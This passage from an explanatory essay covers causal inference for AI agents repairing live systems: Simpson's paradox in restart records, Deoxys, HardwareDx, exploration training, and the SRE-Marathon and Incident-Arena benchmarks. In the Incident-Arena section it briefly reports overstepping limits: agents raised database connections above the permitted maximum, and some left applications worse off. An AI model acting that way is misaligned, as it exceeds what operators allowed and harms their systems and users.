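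These worlds are invented and have an explicit, unusual rule, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents make such mistakes on real systems. The shop does have real examples, though. Fetching a message from the order queue hides it from the program that ships orders, and opening a single-use link uses it up. Zhang suggests that reminders may work better in each tool's description than in the prompt, but hasn't tested this. Kovalenko and Redchych put effect labels in function descriptions and found no measurable benefit.

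### Restarts that work but look harmful

Even if looking used no resources and did no harm, it might not show what a repair will do. Suppose the shop has records of 200 incidents, and engineers restarted the checkout program in half of them.

| Severity | Recovered with a restart | Recovered without a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Mild | 19 of 20 (95%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
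| All incidents | 59 of 100 (59%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

Recovery was more common with a restart than without one in both severe and mild incidents, but less common overall. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, happened here because engineers restarted the program in most severe incidents, which were less likely to recover anyway, and in few mild ones.

If the agent knows the severity, it can correct for this. It asks what would happen if engineers restarted the program in every incident, regardless of severity. Half the incidents are severe, so the expected recovery rate is

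0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 95% = 72.5%

Without any restarts, it would be

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 85% = 57.5%

Restarts therefore raise the recovery rate by 15 percentage points, provided that severity is the only thing that affected both the engineers' choices and the outcome.

If nobody logged the severity, the agent sees only the last row. The records then fit equally well with a system in which severity matters and restarts help, and one in which all incidents are alike and restarts do harm. With a million more records of the same kind, the agent could estimate the 59% and 74% more precisely, but it still couldn't tell which system the shop has.

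The records do limit how large the effect of restarting could be. Engineers restarted the program in 100 of the 200 incidents, and 59 of those recovered. Of the 100 incidents without a restart, 74 recovered. If engineers had restarted the program every time, between 59 and 159 incidents would have recovered. If they had never restarted it, between 74 and 174 would have. Always restarting, compared with never restarting, could therefore lower the recovery rate by as much as 57.5 percentage points or raise it by as much as 42.5.

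### What assumptions and prior knowledge add

In general, observations alone do not determine the effects of interventions. Different systems can produce identical records and still respond differently when someone starts choosing actions in a new way. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) use the standard notation for this difference in *Deoxys*. *P*(*Y* | *A*) is the probability of outcome *Y* among cases where someone happened to take action *A*. *P*(*Y* | do(*A*)) is the probability of *Y* if someone takes action *A* regardless of the circumstances. For the shop's restarts, the first is 59% and the second is 72.5%.

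The calculation with known severity is an example of the formula

*P*(*Y* | do(*A*)) = Σ *P*(*Y* | *A*, *X*) *P*(*X*)

where the sum runs over the possible values of *X*, the recorded circumstances. The formula works only if *X* accounts for everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. *X* must also leave out anything the action itself changed. If engineers rated severity after the restart, for example, a successful restart might turn a severe incident into a "mild" one, and correcting for the rating would hide part of the benefit. The logs can't show whether these conditions hold, so the agent needs to know how people made their decisions and recorded the facts.

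Even without records of past restarts, an agent can use a program's code to predict what a restart will do. If the code shows that the payment program never clears its memory, for example, the agent can predict that a restart will help only for a while. It may not be able to learn this from reading more logs. But the prediction assumes that the code matches the running program and that nothing important lies outside the code.

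If an ordinary routine, such as a nightly timer, restarts half the servers regardless of their condition, the agent can compare those servers with the others. Otherwise, the owners can create a comparison by tossing a coin in each incident where both choices are acceptable. A shop with one incident a week would need about 310 incidents, or six years, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 57.5% to 72.5%.

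### Deoxys and HardwareDx

Deoxys is an example of what can be learned from past records when the assumptions are plausible. Microsoft built it to choose between restarting an unresponsive Azure server and moving its virtual machines elsewhere. Narya learned from randomized trials of different repairs, but Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid trying the wrong repair on many servers, so they trained Deoxys on records of 20,218 past failures instead.

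Deoxys first predicts the downtime from signals such as error codes and the number of virtual machines. It also predicts which action the old policy would have chosen. It then compares the errors of the two predictions, using the equation

downtime − predicted downtime = θ(*X*) × (action − predicted action) + noise

The action is 1 for moving the machines and 0 for restarting, and θ(*X*) is the estimated effect of moving them instead of restarting. Suppose the signals predict 10 minutes of downtime and a 70% chance that the old policy moves the machines. The policy moves them, and the downtime is 8.5 minutes. That is 1.5 minutes lower than predicted, and the action is 0.3 higher than predicted (1 instead of 0.7), which suggests that moving the machines saves 1.5 / 0.3 = 5 minutes. Deoxys fits θ to thousands of cases because a single case is weak evidence.

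This method assumes that the recorded signals account for the old policy's choices. That is fairly safe here because the policy was an automatic rule that used known signals, whereas an engineer might have used a clue that nobody recorded. The method also needs similar cases in which the policy chose differently, and some exist because its choices were partly random.

Zhang and colleagues still checked the result by randomly assigning servers to Deoxys or the old policy between February and June 2023. Average downtime was 53% lower with Deoxys, and interruptions were 49.5% less frequent. This test was less risky than assigning repairs at random, because both policies took each server's condition into account. The result supports learning from records, but the strongest evidence for Deoxys came from an intervention.

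*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system at Google with a similar aim. Its model diagnoses broken machines used for AI and recommends what technicians should repair. When the model learns from past repairs, it excludes actions that technicians rarely took in similar situations. With so few examples, it may greatly overestimate an action's chance of success, and the action could damage the machine. This restriction makes the recommendations safer, but it also prevents the model from learning that a rare repair works best.

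HardwareDx mainly uses another method, which learns from experts' labels of faulty parts and then follows a fixed repair plan for each kind of part. In a randomized production test, this method reduced average repair time by 18.3% on one type of machine and 16.1% on another. The test therefore supports combining observations with expert knowledge, but it didn't include the method that learns directly from past repairs.

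### Training agents to explore first

An agent also has to know what to look for. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed agents in simulated worlds with no task to complete and measured how much they discovered. For each world, the researchers listed facts that a good explorer should find, such as where objects are and which actions work, and scored agents by the share of those facts they discovered within 100 steps.

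Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of them on average. Training it to finish ordinary tasks with reinforcement learning made it a worse explorer, lowering that figure to 18.8%. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model from 2025, found 89.5%. The researchers then gave each explorer's notes to the original Qwen3-4B to use in its tasks. Compared with having no notes, its own incomplete notes lowered its success rate by 2.2 percentage points, while those from Claude Opus 4.5 raised it by 8.6 points.

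Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of tasks and exploration, rewarding it during exploration for the share of facts it found. The model then completed 77.2% of tasks directly and 79.5% when it could explore first, compared with 73.9% and 73.5% for the same model trained only on tasks. The mixed training therefore helped even when the model could not explore first, and it taught the model to benefit from exploring when it could.

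However, the agent acts on these worlds to explore them, opening containers, picking up objects and trying out recipes, and it can't damage anything that matters. The results support learning about a system before starting a task, but they don't show that reading alone teaches enough. The shop's agent could explore this way on a fork, but not on the live system.

### From diagnosis to repair

Tests on running systems show that agents often find a fault without repairing it. In SRE-Marathon, agents looked after three simulated applications while about 60 faults appeared over an hour. To get full credit for a fault, an agent had to connect it to the right alerts, identify its cause and repair it before the benchmark removed it. The best-scoring agent connected 77.5% of faults to alerts and identified the cause of 49.1%, but repaired only 1.7%. The system with the highest repair rate, 2.4%,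 followed fixed rules and used no language model.

The conditions were unusually hard. About six faults were active at a time, each lasted only 4 to 12 minutes, and the agents could start work only every two minutes. The tests also used relatively cheap models. In one run, Claude Code using such a model found the faulty service but tried three wrong changes before making the right one too late. Some agents left the applications worse off than if they had done nothing. In the worst case, failed and slow requests affected about 50% more traffic than in the comparison runs without an agent.

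Fu, Drabla and colleagues' *Incident-Arena* (2026) gave agents more time, an hour for each of 20 repair tasks. An attempt succeeded only if the application worked under continuing traffic, the repair lasted, and the agent changed only what the task allowed. The best of the tested model settings succeeded in about 64% of attempts.

Across all models, agents made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but 672 of those attempts still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the application had recovered, often because it had not cleaned up the damage the fault had already done. In nearly all the others, the agent failed a safety check. For example, some agents corrected the number of database connections and then raised it above the permitted maximum.

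Agents that made fewer than five read-only checks after a full fix succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 52% for those that made nine or more. These figures don't show that checking does harm, because agents may check more when they see that a repair is going badly. The restart records have the same weakness. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern within individual tasks for agents that waited longer before finishing. Comparing attempts within a task rules out differences between tasks as the explanation, but not differences between the attempts themselves.

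Fu and colleagues cite two other results that point to the same gap. In the R2Act study, 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair. In DBA-Bench, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of problems and the best automated system only 17.9%. An agent with a correct diagnosis knows what went wrong, but to repair the system safely, it also has to predict how the system will respond and recognize when the system has recovered.

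### How to test whether observation is enough

Researchers could measure how much observation an agent needs by giving it different amounts before the same repair. They would introduce several hundred different faults into realistic systems and make identical forks of each broken system. Every agent would then choose a repair after one of these levels of access:

| Level | What the agent can use before choosing |
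|---|---|
| 1 | Alerts only |
| 2 | Alerts, logs and measurements |
| 3 | All of these, plus the code, settings and records of past repairs |
| 4 | All of these, plus one trial repair on a separate fork |

Before acting, the agent would predict the effect of each plausible repair and of doing nothing. The researchers would run each option on its own fork and compare the results with the predictions. They would count a repair as successful only if the system recovered under traffic, stayed healthy after a restart and had no unrelated damage. They would also record any harm caused by the agent's observation, such as slower service and unnecessary reading of personal data.

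The experiment would test every level on the same faults, so harder faults couldn't make one level look worse, as severe incidents did in the restart records. With about 350 faults per level, it would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 70%. The faults would need to differ, because repeated attempts at the same 20 tasks provide less evidence about new systems.

Some systems should come in pairs that give the agent exactly the same information at the first three levels but need different repairs. An agent that only reads could not choose correctly more than half the time on these pairs, so a confident prediction about them would be unjustified. On the other systems, if agents did as well at level 3 as at level 4, reading would be enough for faults of that kind. If they did clearly better at level 4, the agent would need a trial, or knowledge from someone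 who had already seen the repair's effect.

Forks leave out real customers and outside services, so the best policy would still need a test in production. The owners of many similar systems could randomly assign a whole policy to each system, as Microsoft did with Deoxys, and limit each policy to repairs they already consider acceptable.
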